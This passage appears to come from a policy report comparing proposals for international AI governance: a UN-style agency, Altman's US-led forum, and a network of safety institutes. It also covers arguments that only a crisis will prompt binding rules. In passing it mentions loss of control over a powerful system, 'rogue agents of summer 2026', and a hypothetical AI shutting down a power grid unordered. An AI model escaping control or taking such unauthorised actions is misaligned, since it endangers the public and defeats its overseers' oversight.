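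Sam Altman's forum would instead put the United States in charge. OpenAI had already backed a US-led body in May 2026, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). That body would develop safety benchmarks and share information about risks. Altman's July proposal gives countries a stronger reason to follow the rules, since those that do would get access to the technology. But China is unlikely to accept rules from a body led by its main rival, and it can build its own models if it loses access to American ones.

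*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) objects that Altman's proposal leaves out the UN, where every country has a seat. It proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting and help governments build up their regulators, without licensing every model. A coalition of willing countries could start the agency, so that the United States and China couldn't hold it up. But it would then begin without the two countries whose race it most needs to influence.

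In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) prefers a network to a central agency. He cites the response to the Morris worm of 1988, the first major attack on the internet. Organisations around the world set up their own emergency teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them. He wants AI institutes to develop in the same way, with common test methods, secure ways to exchange sensitive findings, and accreditation to show which institutes can safely handle frontier models. Kerry and colleagues make a similar case and add that a network with many routes for information can keep working when one part fails.

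| Design | Who would lead | What a national body would do | What a country would lose by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | UN members or a coalition | Report incidents and apply common standards | Nothing specified so far |
| Altman's forum | The United States | Show that the country follows the rules | Access to American technology |
| Network of institutes | Nobody | Test models and share results with its counterparts | Some shared results and expertise |

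A network would probably produce trustworthy information soonest, because several institutes could check each other's tests. But it has no way to penalise a country that refuses to take part, and it depends on companies and their governments for access to models. One government can easily cut off that access, as the US government did to Britain's institute. Komaitis's comparison with the internet is weaker because, as he recognises, AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

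Countries can combine these designs. Chesterman and Hall would place the existing network of institutes inside their agency. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI organisations, raises the possibility of a small central institution that coordinates many others. A national body that can test models and speak for its government would be useful in any of these arrangements, so a country can create one before it knows which design will be adopted.

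### Would it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better designs will persuade the United States and China to accept binding rules. They expect governments to act only after a disaster, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or loss of control over a powerful system, because a crisis weakens the people who would normally block an agreement. The 2008 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. The worldwide WannaCry attack in 2017 led several governments to strengthen their national cyber authorities.

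A crisis leaves little time for drafting, so they want governments to prepare treaties in advance, in separate parts that countries can adopt quickly. The drafts would include agreed red lines. Governments would also decide beforehand which conditions trigger emergency powers and who may use them, subject to democratic control. In their case studies, countries responded best when they already had the necessary institutions, experts and monitoring.

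The response to Chernobyl supports this advice. Governments agreed on the early notification convention quickly, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, the year before the explosion. Negotiators could turn those guidelines into law.

Chesterman and Hall warn that if the world waits for a crisis before building serious institutions, it will already have failed. The Chatham House paper also calls for preparation to start now, and differs from them mainly over whether governments will accept a strong institution before anything terrible happens. The rogue agents of summer 2026 were a mild test, which led to the Finnish-Norwegian call and the US–China channel but to no binding limit.

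A larger crisis could also speed up the race, as Sputnik did. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid and the government suspected a foreign state, demands for retaliation and faster development might overwhelm support for any draft treaty. The outcome could depend on whether the country's AI body could establish within days that nobody had ordered the shutdown, and whether the government and the public believed that finding.
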